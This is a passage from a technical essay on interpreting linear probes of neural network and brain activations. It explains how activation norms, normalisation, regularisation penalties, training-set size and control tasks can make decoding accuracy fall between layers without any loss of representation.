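The comparison is confounded because voxels that strongly preferred one category also tended to have higher noise correlations with voxels that preferred the other. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from a stronger signal. The researchers also ran simulations that varied selectivity and noise correlations separately, and the results support a distinct benefit from the correlations.

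A classifier also has to be able to use the correlations. Vizioli and colleagues compared three types of classifier and found that naive Bayes, which assumes that noise in different voxels is independent, was less accurate overall than the two that don't. They think this assumption is probably the reason. Correlations also matter for judging how far to trust a prediction. Van Bergen and Jehee (*Modeling correlated noise is necessary to decode uncertainty*, 2017) note that most decoding algorithms give only the most likely stimulus, although noise makes that estimate uncertain.

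### Measurement noise and background variation

Smith and colleagues' explanation depends on noise that stays the same size when the brain's response shrinks. A scanner adds such noise, but a researcher can read a network's activations almost exactly as the network computed them.

To see the difference, suppose that the whole neural response, including its background variation, is multiplied by a factor s. If the scanner then adds independent noise with standard deviation τ, discriminability is

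d′ = sΔ / √(s²σ² + τ²)

If τ is zero, s cancels and accuracy does not change. With Δ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the two situations compare as follows:

| Response multiplied by | Accuracy with scanner noise (τ = 1) | Accuracy with exact readings (τ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 98% |

Repeating the contrast experiment on an image-recognition network would therefore give a very different result. The same grating produces practically the same activation every time, so there would be no noise between repetitions. With only two images, a probe could be perfectly accurate at 1 per cent contrast, provided the two activations differed at all. To produce errors, the researcher would have to vary something else, such as the position of the grating or the width of its stripes, and this variation would then be the background. If lower contrast shrank the effects of orientation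 and of the background on the activations by the same factor, the best probe's accuracy would stay the same.

The amplitude effect does carry over when the probed feature shrinks and the rest of the activation does not, because the other features then act like scanner noise. Limited training data strengthen the effect, since the probe has to estimate the class means from examples that also contain those other features. The smaller the true difference between the means, the larger the relative error in its estimated direction.

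A penalty on the probe's weights can also act much like scanner noise. In linear regression, penalising the squared weights gives the same solution, on average, as training on activations with added random noise of a fixed size. This is why shrinking the activations can hurt a regularised probe.

Rounding usually matters less, because the error in ordinary floating-point numbers shrinks along with the numbers. But it can hide a small signal in a large coordinate. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores values between 64 and 128 in steps of 0.5, so a difference of 0.1 in a value near 100 may disappear. The closest equivalent to scanner noise is noise of a fixed size that an experimenter adds to the activations.

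### Decodability and representation

Correcting for amplitude and noise would still not settle how accuracy relates to representation. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", the principle that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information. This definition is closer to strength as influence than to discriminability.

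The best argument for the dictum is that a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, roughly as a neuron further along the pathway could. If the classifier can read the information, the brain presumably can too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. For example, neuroscientists know that V1 represents orientation, but they disagree about whether classifiers decode it from uneven sampling of orientation-selective neurons, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus.

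Comparing areas by accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In one study, a classifier decoded the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode motion direction, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. The number of voxels may matter here too. Sandberg and colleagues cite another study in which the motion area matched earlier visual areas only when the classifiers used the same number of voxels from each.

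Poor decoding is just as hard to interpret. In macaques, researchers could not decode the identity of a face from scans of the anterior face patches, although recordings from single neurons show that these areas represent identity strongly.

A link with behaviour helps show that the brain uses the decoded information, though Ritchie and colleagues do not consider it sufficient. In one experiment, researchers decoded the shape category of objects from brain activity while people judged the objects' shape. Decoding from the lateral occipital complex worked only on trials that the person got right, while decoding from earlier visual areas worked equally well on right and wrong trials, which suggests that the information in the earlier areas did not drive the answer. But even when decoding tracks behaviour, the region may only carry information that correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere.

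Part of this criticism is less serious for artificial networks, where researchers can read every coordinate instead of inferring the activity of thousands of neurons from one voxel. The argument for the dictum is also somewhat stronger there, because the next layer of a transformer computes weighted sums of the normalised activation. But those weights may be unlike the probe's. In the example of formality and tense, later layers did not use the feature that was easier to decode.

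## Changes in the overall size of activations

Activations usually have much larger norms near the end of a transformer than near the start, so comparing a probe at layer 12 with one at layer 30 also means comparing activations of very different sizes.

Multiplying every activation in a layer by the same factor does not change the accuracy of the best refitted probe. But activation norms can also differ between examples. These differences can lower accuracy by adding variation unrelated to the label, or raise it by carrying information about the label.

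### Why norms grow with depth

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) attributes the growth to the residual stream. Each layer adds a vector to the stream, which can reduce the stream's norm only if the vector points partly in the opposite direction. If the stream has a norm of 10, a perpendicular update of length 1 raises the norm to 10.05, and an update in the same direction raises it to 11. Early in training, layer outputs tend to point in roughly the same direction as their inputs, so the norm can grow almost in proportion to the number of layers.

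As the stream gets longer, each update changes its direction less. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a stream of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by 0.6 degrees. A late layer could compensate with larger outputs, but this would require larger weights, which training usually penalises. The layer also receives a normalised copy of the stream, so it cannot adjust its output to the stream's length at a particular token.

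Figliolia and Millidge built a network that avoids this by scaling each layer's output to the current norm and removing the part that points along the stream. In their experiments, norms in standard networks were up to 120 times as large as in this design. That figure compares two designs, so it does not measure how much the norm grows between the first and last layers of one network. They acknowledge that late layers may also change the stream so little because they are only refining a nearly finished prediction.

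### A constant component dilutes the signal

Suppose activations have a component of 1 along the feature direction for true statements and −1 for false ones. Every activation also has a component of 3 in a perpendicular direction. Each activation's norm is then √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, so unit normalisation shrinks the feature component from ±1 to ±0.316. If later layers raise only the perpendicular component, from 3 to 12, the norm becomes 12.04 and the normalised feature component shrinks to ±0.083.

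| Constant component | Norm | Δ in the raw stream | Δ after unit normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.16 | 2 | 0.632 |
| 12 | 12.04 | 2 | 0.166 |

The signal is as large as before in the raw stream but 74 per cent smaller when it reaches the next layer. That layer would need weights 3.8 times as large along the feature direction to respond as strongly. The feature may therefore have less influence on the output, although the learned weights in the normalisation step can offset some of the loss.

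A refitted probe need not lose any accuracy. With added background variation that has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the feature direction, d′ in the raw stream is 4 and accuracy is 98 per cent in both rows, because a component that is the same for every example adds nothing to the covariance.

The same holds after normalisation. If t is an activation's component along the feature direction and k is the constant component, normalisation changes t to t/√(t² + k²). This has the same sign as t, so a cut-off at zero misclassifies the same examples whether k is 3 or 12.

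Signal amplitude would thus drop sharply when measured on normalised activations, but not at all when measured on raw activations. Both measurements would be correct, but only the normalised one is relevant to the next layer's input.

### Norms that vary between examples

Variation in the norm between examples is more likely to affect a probe. Suppose Δ is 2 and the background along the feature direction has a standard deviation of 1, which gives 84 per cent accuracy. Suppose also that the common mean m has a component of 10 along that direction. If each activation is multiplied by its own random factor, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the common component varies by about 0.8 between examples. This raises the total standard deviation to about 1.3 and lowers accuracy along this direction to about 78 per cent. If the factor's standard deviation is 0.53, accuracy falls to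 about 57 per cent.

These losses apply to a probe that uses only the feature direction. A refitted probe can recover most of the accuracy if the random factor can also be estimated from another direction. Suppose another direction has a mean of 100, a background of 1 and no signal. Subtracting a tenth of it from the score removes the common component of 10, and accuracy returns to about 84 per cent. Variation in the norm therefore most harms probes that ignore correlations, such as the difference between class means, and probes with too few training examples to learn the correction.

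How much norms vary depends on the model and the choice of tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the variation in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, at the layer three quarters of the way through each model. They divided the standard deviation of the norm by its mean and averaged the result over ten collections of text.

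At the last token of a prompt, the variation was between 6.0 and 8.8 per cent in the six Llama and Qwen models, but 52.7 per cent in Gemma-2-9B-it. In Gemma, it ranged from 17 per cent on biomedical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the cause is Gemma's design, which also normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream.

Pooling all tokens of a prompt raised the variation in activation size to between 100 and 479 per cent. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token often has an exceptionally large norm, and pooling mixes it with the ordinary ones. The inputs to a probe trained on every token therefore vary far more in size than the inputs to one trained only on last tokens.

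### The three-probe control

A researcher can test whether the norm matters to a probe by training three probes on the same labelled examples:

1. Train a probe on the raw activations h and measure its held-out accuracy.
2. Divide each activation by its own norm, and train a new probe on h/‖h‖. The second probe can use only the direction of each activation.
3. Train a third probe on the single number ‖h‖, which says nothing about direction.

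All three should use the same division into training and test examples, since otherwise small differences between them may be due to the split. The possible results suggest different explanations:

| Raw | Unit-normalised | Norm only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Chance | Direction carries the label |
| High | Chance | High | Norm carries the label |
| High | High | High | Either is enough |
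| High | Lower | Weak | The label depends on direction and norm together |
| Low | Higher | Chance | Variation in the norm disturbs the raw probe |

To explain a drop between two layers, a researcher would need to run all three probes at both layers. If raw accuracy falls but normalised accuracy does not, either the norm varies more or it no longer predicts the label. The norm-only probe helps to distinguish these cases because its accuracy falls only in the second. If raw and normalised accuracy both fall while the norm-only probe stays at chance, the cause is probably something other than the norm.

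Aparin and Gaintseva ran this control on their seven models with four datasets. One contained true and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA), two contained positive and negative reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), and one contained toxic and harmless comments (CivilComments). Averaged over the four datasets, their accuracies were:

| Model | Norm variation | Raw | Unit-normalised | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
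| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |

In none of the 28 combinations of model and dataset did the raw and normalised probes differ by more than 0.9 percentage points. The normalised probe did better in ten combinations, the raw probe in thirteen, and they tied in five. Norm-only accuracy ranged from 45.2 to 57.9 per cent. For these concepts, then, almost everything that a linear probe uses is in the direction of the activation. (The norm was not irrelevant to the models themselves. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered them strongly, it affected how fluent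 their text remained.)

The norm may still carry a little information about truth. All seven norm-only probes scored above 50 per cent on TruthfulQA, and the highest score was 57.9 per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the raw and normalised probes for that model and dataset both scored 70.1 per cent, so including the norm did not improve the raw probe's accuracy.

Gemma had the lowest raw accuracy on all four datasets. Its highly variable norms cannot be the main reason, because normalisation should then have raised accuracy, and it left accuracy almost unchanged. On TruthfulQA, Gemma's raw probe reached only 57.6 per cent, so there was little signal for normalisation to remove.

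### Why normalised probes usually match raw ones

Unit normalisation divides w · x by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. A probe whose cut-off is at w · x = 0 therefore classifies every example the same way before and after normalisation, which makes the close match less surprising.

Most probes also have an offset c, which normalisation does not divide. A probe can often do without the offset if all activations share a constant component. When this component has size k along a unit vector v, adding (c/k)v to the weights adds exactly c to every raw score. The probe then needs no offset, so normalisation cannot affect its decisions. A large constant component can therefore make it easier for a probe to work despite normalisation, although it can also dilute the signal.

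### Where unit normalisation misleads

Normalisation removes the signal completely if two classes lie on one ray from the origin and differ only in length. Suppose all activations in one class equal 2v and all activations in the other equal 6v, where v is a unit vector. A linear probe on the raw activations can separate them perfectly with a cut-off at length 4, but after normalisation every activation is v. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent even though the network represents the difference clearly. Normalisation could have a somewhat similar effect on any feature whose stronger cases lie further out along the same direction.

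In this example the norm-only probe would be perfect, so the three-probe control would reveal the problem. It is harder to spot when the label depends on direction and norm together. Consider a layer with two coordinates and four equally common activations:

| Activation | Class | Norm | Ratio of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | Negative | 5.0 | 1.33 |
| (6, 3) | Positive | 6.7 | 2.00 |
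| (4, 12) | Negative | 12.6 | 0.33 |
| (6, 12) | Positive | 13.4 | 0.50 |

A linear probe on the raw activations classifies all four examples correctly with a cut-off at 5 on the first coordinate. The norm-only probe gets at most three right, because negative and positive examples alternate as the norm increases. Normalisation leaves only the ratio of the coordinates, and the classes also alternate as that ratio increases, so a linear probe again gets at most three right. The activations have no constant component that could replace the offset.

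The norm-only probe can also miss differences between classes. If one class always has a norm of 10 and the other has norms of 5 and 15 equally often, their average norms are equal. Logistic regression on the norm therefore stays at chance, although a cut-off at 7.5 would classify 75 per cent of the examples correctly. Plotting the norms for each class is an easy way to check for this.

Normalisation can also create differences where the raw activations had none. If one class is at (0, 3) and another is at (10, 3), their second coordinates are equal, but after normalisation they are 1 and 0.29. A researcher who measured amplitude one coordinate at a time on normalised activations might conclude that the second coordinate carries the feature, when the difference comes only from the second class's larger norm.

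### Regressing out norm and confidence

A researcher can also statistically remove whatever the norm predicts, instead of dividing by the norm. The same method works for other quantities that might explain a probe's success. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied it to probes that predict a model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Such a probe could do well just by detecting output confidence, the highest probability the model gives to any next token, because loss tends to be low where confidence is high.

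Carmichael fitted a linear regression that predicts the loss from confidence and the norm. He then labelled each token by whether its loss was above or below this prediction, and trained a linear probe on those labels.

For the evaluation, he converted the probe's scores, the losses, confidence and the norm into ranks. He then removed from the scores and the losses whatever the ranks of confidence and norm could predict, and correlated the remainders. The result is a partial correlation. With a single control variable z, the formula is

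partial correlation = (r_sl − r_sz · r_lz) / √((1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_lz²))

Here r_sl is the correlation between probe score and loss, r_sz is the correlation between probe score and the control variable, and r_lz is the correlation between loss and the control variable.

On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the raw correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514. Controlling for confidence reduced it to 0.289, and adding the norm as a control left it at 0.289. Adding the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, reduced it to 0.211.

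Across 14 models, the standard controls for confidence and norm removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8 to 75.8 per cent. In GPT-2, all of the reduction came from confidence. This agrees with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that the norm adds little, but the norm may matter more in the other 13 models. The average is for probes for loss and should not be applied to probes for sentiment or tense, which are much less likely to depend on output confidence.

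A probe's score can become less correlated with the loss entirely because it has become less correlated with a control variable, such as the model's uncertainty. Suppose that at one layer the score has a correlation of 0.50 with the loss, and both have a correlation of 0.60 with uncertainty. The partial correlation between the score and the loss, controlling for uncertainty, is 0.22. At a later layer, the score's correlation with uncertainty has dropped to 0.30 and its correlation with the loss to 0.35, but the partial correlation is still 0.22.

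Partial correlations can fall too. Carmichael tracked two models from Pythia, a family trained on the same text. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the partial correlation fell from 0.315 early in training to 0.246 at the end. In the model with 1.4 billion, it fell from 0.297 to 0.106, although this model predicted text better than the smaller one. Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal in the larger model. A more flexible, non-linear probe recovered only a little of it.

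"Erased" may be too strong here as well. Like d′, a partial correlation depends on signal relative to background, so a growing background could have caused the fall. Carmichael also had to recalculate losses, confidence and labels at every checkpoint because they all change as the model learns, so the probe was predicting a different quantity late in training. If confidence had come to account for more of the predictable part of the loss, the remainder would be harder to predict even if the representation had stayed the same. Comparisons between layers have a similar problem, since each layer has its own norms and therefore slightly different labels.

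Regression can also remove the information a probe is meant to find. In the example of two classes on one ray, the classes differ only in norm, so controlling for the norm would remove the whole difference between them. Controlling for confidence can have a similar effect, because a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy ought to be related to its confidence. Carmichael's controls measure what a probe adds to confidence, which is useful for catching errors that confidence misses, but they don't measure everything the network represents about its errors.

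### Raw, unit, orthogonal and strict probes

Normalisation can be combined with removing output information. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, separate the effects of the two by comparing four versions of a probe. Their probes are random directions that they choose once and keep fixed, so any change in the result must come from the network.

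The last linear layer of a network, the readout, turns an activation h into the output Wh. It responds only to the part of h that lies in certain directions, the row space of W, and ignores the perpendicular part, h⊥. In the network that Chandrasekhar and Melnyk trained to estimate the orientation of surfaces in photographs, activations have 128 coordinates but the readout uses only three directions. For a random direction a, with perpendicular part a⊥, the four versions are:

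- Raw: a · h.
- Unit: a · h/‖h‖, which removes differences in norm.
- Orthogonal: a⊥ · h⊥, which removes the part of the activation that the readout uses.
- Strict: a⊥ · h⊥/(‖a⊥‖‖h⊥‖), which removes the readout part first and then normalises what is left.

The order of operations matters in the strict version. If a researcher normalised first, the size of the readout part would still affect the result, because it contributes to ‖h‖.

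Chandrasekhar and Melnyk tested whether these projections predict the difficulty of an example, defined as the error that the fully trained network makes on it. They did this for surface orientation, for filling in missing parts of images and for image classification, with five training runs each. One of their measures, linear alignment, is the share of variation in the projections that lines up with difficulty. From the start of training to the end, it changed by the following amounts, in thousandths:

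| Version | Surface orientation | Filling in images | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | +7.27 | +3.88 | −0.11 |
| Unit | −0.92 | +3.93 | −0.19 |
| Orthogonal | +9.26 | +8.00 | +0.05 |
| Strict | −0.79 | +8.73 | −0.25 |

For surface orientation, the increase disappears when the activations are scaled to unit length, whether or not the readout part is removed. The paper attributes the near-zero strict result to the two controls together, but normalisation alone is enough to produce it. The raw increase therefore seems to depend on the norm. For filling in images, normalisation makes almost no difference, while removing the readout part roughly doubles the increase.

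Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also fitted a flexible curve to each projection and measured the share of the variation in difficulty that it explained on new images. For surface orientation, this share rose by 0.036 with raw activations and by 0.038 with normalised ones. The directions of the activations had therefore become more informative about difficulty, but mostly in a nonlinear way that linear alignment does not measure.

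Random directions are also much less sensitive than trained probes. In the classification network, the squared correlation between a trained linear probe's predictions and difficulty rose from 0.011 to 0.189 during training. For random directions, it rose only from 0.0019 to 0.0023. A random direction's sensitivity to a feature is roughly proportional to the feature's share of the total variance, whereas training can move a probe toward the direction with the highest d′. If other features grow, a fixed random probe may no longer detect a feature that a refitted probe still decodes as accurately as before.

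## How the fitting of the probe can produce a drop

Rescaling a layer doesn't change the accuracy of the best refitted probe, but training may not find that probe. Researchers penalise large weights, train on a limited number of examples and stop after a limited number of steps. Any of these can make accuracy fall from one layer to the next even if both layers represent the feature equally well.

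### Why a penalty makes a probe sensitive to scale

Ridge regression, the simplest penalised probe, codes the labels y as +1 and −1 and looks for the weights w and offset c that minimise

average of (w · x + c − y)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty discourages the large weights that a probe needs to fit chance patterns in its training data.

Suppose a layer multiplies every activation by s. The probe then needs weights 1/s times as large to produce the same scores, which multiplies the penalty term by 1/s². Training on the rescaled activations with penalty λ therefore gives the same predictions as training on the original ones with penalty λ/s². For example, shrinking activations tenfold has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times stronger. The same is true of logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty.

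With equally common classes and plenty of data, the ridge weights point along

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty acts as if the background variance were larger by λ in every direction. This hardly matters where the variance is far above λ, but where it is far below, the probe gives the direction much less weight than it deserves.

Take a layer with two uncorrelated coordinates. In the quiet one, the class means are 0.2 apart and the background has a standard deviation of 0.05, so d′ is 4. In the loud one, both numbers are 1, so d′ is 1. The best probe gives the quiet coordinate 80 times as much weight as the loud one. With λ = 0.001, the weights are

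- quiet: 0.2/(0.0025 + 0.001) = 57.1
- loud: 1/(1 + 0.001) = 1.0

This is close enough to the best ratio for an accuracy of 98 per cent. Now multiply all activations by 0.1 and keep λ the same:

- quiet: 0.02/(0.000025 + 0.001) = 19.5
- loud: 0.1/(0.01 + 0.001) = 9.1

The quiet coordinate now gets only about twice the weight of the loud one, and accuracy falls to 76 per cent.

| Activations multiplied by | λ | Quiet weight ÷ loud weight | d′ | Accuracy |
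|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 57 | 4.11 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 2.1 | 1.42 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 57 | 4.11 | 98% |

A penalty 100 times weaker restores the full accuracy, so the network has lost nothing. At the smallest scale, the probe's direction is almost the difference between the class means, which ignores how noisy each coordinate is.

Real probes can lose even more accuracy. Most software sets the penalty through a constant C, which multiplies the training errors, so a small C means a strong penalty. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a logistic probe with 11 classes and 64,000 training examples whose accuracy at one layer fell from 0.978 to 0.418 when C was set to one divided by the number of examples.

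### Standardising, relative penalties and penalty sweeps

The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples. This differs from unit normalisation, which rescales each activation. If a layer multiplies everything by 0.1, the means and standard deviations shrink by the same factor, so the standardised activations stay the same. In the example, accuracy would be 98 per cent at every scale. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes standardising before ridge regression as the convention.

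Standardising activations seems to be less of a convention in probing. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier work trained probes on raw activations. The paper standardises them because it found that the variances of individual coordinates can differ substantially between layers.

Another option is to set λ to a fixed fraction of the activations' largest variance in any direction. When the activations in the example shrink tenfold, the largest background variance falls from 1 to 0.01, so λ falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 and accuracy stays at 98 per cent.

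But a relative penalty can also cause a drop. Suppose only the loud coordinate changes, with its amplitude and standard deviation both growing from 1 to 10. The best probe would be just as accurate as before. But the relative penalty rises with the largest variance, from 0.001 to 0.1. This suppresses the quiet coordinate, and accuracy falls to 76 per cent. This could easily happen in a residual stream to which later layers add large new features.

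Standardising prevents this if the loud feature has its own coordinate. If the quiet and loud directions run diagonally across two coordinates, dividing by the coordinates' standard deviations shrinks the quiet signal too, and with λ = 0.001 accuracy falls to 81 per cent. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) warns that standardising can also remove some of the signal and make results unstable for variables with very small variance. On a dataset with 40,000 variables, standardising nevertheless raised the AUROC of a penalised logistic regression from 0.76 to 0.86.

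It is therefore safer to try a wide range of penalties at every layer and choose among them using validation examples, which are kept out of both training and the final test. A researcher can also check whether the difference between two layers appears at every penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did this for TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Average probe accuracy over 45 datasets rose by 0.29 to 0.32 between layers 8 and 9 at each of five penalties spanning a 10,000-fold range. Penalty strength would be unlikely to explain a drop that was equally stable across penalties.

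Removing the penalty altogether isn't a good solution, because the probe may then overfit. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) also finds that unpenalised probes favour features that fail when researchers intervene on them. Probes with similar accuracy can also have very different weights. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a truth probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 across four penalty settings, while the features with the largest weights changed considerably.

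### Why crowded representations need large weights

A penalty is most harmful when a probe must distinguish activations that lie close together. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, using Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. They asked the model to count how often one letter occurred in a shuffled sequence of 256 letters, then trained ridge probes to predict the count from the activation at the end of the prompt. A prediction was correct if it rounded to the exact count, so guessing among the 257 possible counts would almost always fail.

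Activation scale changes with depth, so they set each penalty relative to the largest variance at that depth. They tried 34 penalties, from zero to 10,000 times that variance. For each count they used 24 prompt designs for training, 8 for validation and 16 for testing, and they repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They used the validation results to choose the depth and penalty, which were always the output of the first layer and a relative penalty of 10⁻⁷. On the test prompts, these probes were right 66.6 per cent of the time.

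In a separate sweep at that same layer, accuracy first rose and then fell as the penalty weakened:

| Probe | Average weight norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm that reached 50% | 1,202 | 50% or more |
| Smallest norm that reached 60% | 1,542 | 60% or more |
| Best on the path | 2,341 | 67.1% |
| No penalty | 3,440 | 63.3% |

The best figure is slightly too high because the researchers picked it by looking at test accuracy. The overall pattern still makes sense, because a strong penalty keeps the weights too small to separate neighbouring counts, and with no penalty the probe overfits.

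The task requires large weights when the activations for consecutive numbers are close together. The probe's output has to change by 1 between 90 and 91. If the activations for these numbers differ by a vector of length g, the output can change by at most ‖w‖ × g, so the norm of the weights must be at least 1/g. Halving g doubles the minimum norm and quadruples the penalty.

Shaffy and colleagues also explain how such crowding can arise in a single attention layer. Attention takes a weighted average of the input tokens. If a sequence contains only n copies of the token to be counted and a final marker, the result lies at position n/(n + γ) along a line, where γ is the weight of the marker relative to one copy. With γ = 100, going from 0 to 1 copies moves the result by 0.0099, but going from 100 to 101 moves it by only 0.0025. A linear probe cannot make these unequal steps equal. The layer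 can keep the steps nearly equal by making γ very large, but then they are all tiny and the weights used to read them must be large.

At the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the average activations for neighbouring counts also lay closer together at high counts, with gaps between counts from 91 to 100 being 45 per cent as large as gaps between counts from 1 to 10. The selected probes were right 76.5 per cent of the time on counts from 1 to 10 and 62.3 per cent on counts from 91 to 100. Shaffy and colleagues call the two findings consistent but do not claim that crowding caused the errors. The gaps were measured at the last layer, whereas the selected probes come from near the start of the network. The path through the average activations at the last layer is also more curved at high counts, which would lower a linear probe's accuracy even if the gaps were wider.

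### Too few training examples

Limited training data hurts most where the signal is already weak. For a probe that points along the estimated difference between class means, n training examples split evenly between the classes give each coordinate of the estimate an error variance of 4σ²/n. If there are p coordinates with equal and uncorrelated background, the probe achieves

d′ achieved ≈ d′² / √(d′² + 4p/n)

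For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, halving the signal amplitude has these effects:

| Training examples | Accuracy at d′ = 4 | Accuracy at d′ = 2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 67% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 80% | 17 |
| Unlimited | 98% | 84% | 14 |

With 1,000 examples, almost half of the 25-point drop comes from the size of the training set. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, can show this. If the curves for both layers have flattened, more data is unlikely to close the gap between them. If only the later layer's curve is still rising, more examples would probably remove part of the drop.

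In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) found that the accuracy of two probes on identical activations differed by 28.5 percentage points. Both probes sorted bank customers' questions by topic, using the output vectors of a text-embedding model. One was trained on 2,000 examples with a fixed penalty (C = 1) and reached 63.5 per cent accuracy. The other was trained on 10,000 examples and reached 92 per cent. Its penalty was chosen by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out parts of the training data. Tonmoy changed the amount of training data and the penalty together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

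The weaker probe was also misleading about change over time. Its accuracy rose from 63.5 to about 78 per cent while Tonmoy trained the embedding model further on search queries, but the stronger probe's accuracy stayed at about 93 per cent. Tonmoy thinks the weaker probe was gradually picking up structure that the stronger one had picked up from the start. If the training also spread the embeddings further apart, the fixed penalty would have mattered less, which would also have raised the weaker probe's accuracy. If either process ran in reverse, that probe's accuracy would fall and the representation would seem to be getting weaker.

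### Too few steps and too few digits

Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. Plain gradient descent starts with weights of zero and changes them at each step in proportion to the slope of the loss. If activations shrink by a factor of s, the slope shrinks by the same factor, and each change in the weights has s times less effect on the scores. Progress per step therefore falls by a factor of s², the same as for the penalty.

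In the example of the quiet and loud coordinates, suppose the probe has no penalty but trains for only 1,000 steps, with a step size of 0.5 on half the mean squared error. At the original scale it reaches 98 per cent accuracy. After the activations shrink tenfold, it reaches only 73 per cent in the same number of steps, because it learns the loud coordinate quickly and the quiet one hardly at all. It would need 100,000 steps to reach 98 per cent again. Adam, a popular optimiser, adjusts its steps to the size of the gradient, so it would need roughly ten times as many steps rather than a hundred times as many.

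Some programs stop training when the slope falls below a fixed threshold. Smaller activations produce smaller slopes, so such a program may stop too early without warning. Standardising helps here too, and a researcher can check that further training no longer changes the result. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) reran its probes on models of brain recordings this way. It trained on both raw and standardised features, with seven penalties for each, and confirmed that all 840 fits had converged. The findings it was checking held up. However, validation chose the smallest or largest penalty in 45 of 120 cases, so a better one may lie outside the range tested.

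Shaffy and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained a small attention model to classify counts up to 100. The highest score exceeded the second highest by as little as 0.001, so the loss barely changed when the model picked the wrong count. In the available training time, the model classified only 61 per cent of inputs correctly without a learned factor that multiplied all the scores, and 100 per cent with it. Multiplying every score by the same number does not change which one is highest, so the difference came entirely from how fast the model learned.

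Numerical precision sets a further limit. Numbers stored in 32 bits have about seven significant digits, so if a program computes the covariance matrix at this precision, rounding errors can exceed the variance in any direction whose standard deviation is less than about 1/3,000 of the largest. Using 64 bits lowers this threshold to about 1/100,000,000. *lassopack* (2019), which describes a statistics package, notes that standardising the data beforehand can improve precision in difficult problems.

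Shaffy and colleagues fitted their probes in 64-bit precision, but Qwen3-4B had computed the activations in the less precise bfloat16 format. Fitting a probe more precisely cannot recover differences between activations that were lost to that rounding.

### What a probe learns from random labels

A probe with enough data and flexibility may also succeed by learning the task itself, using information that has little to do with the feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can learn this way. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising each word's label.

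Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence about the representation because its selectivity is higher.

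Selectivity can also change how a drop between layers looks:

| Activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

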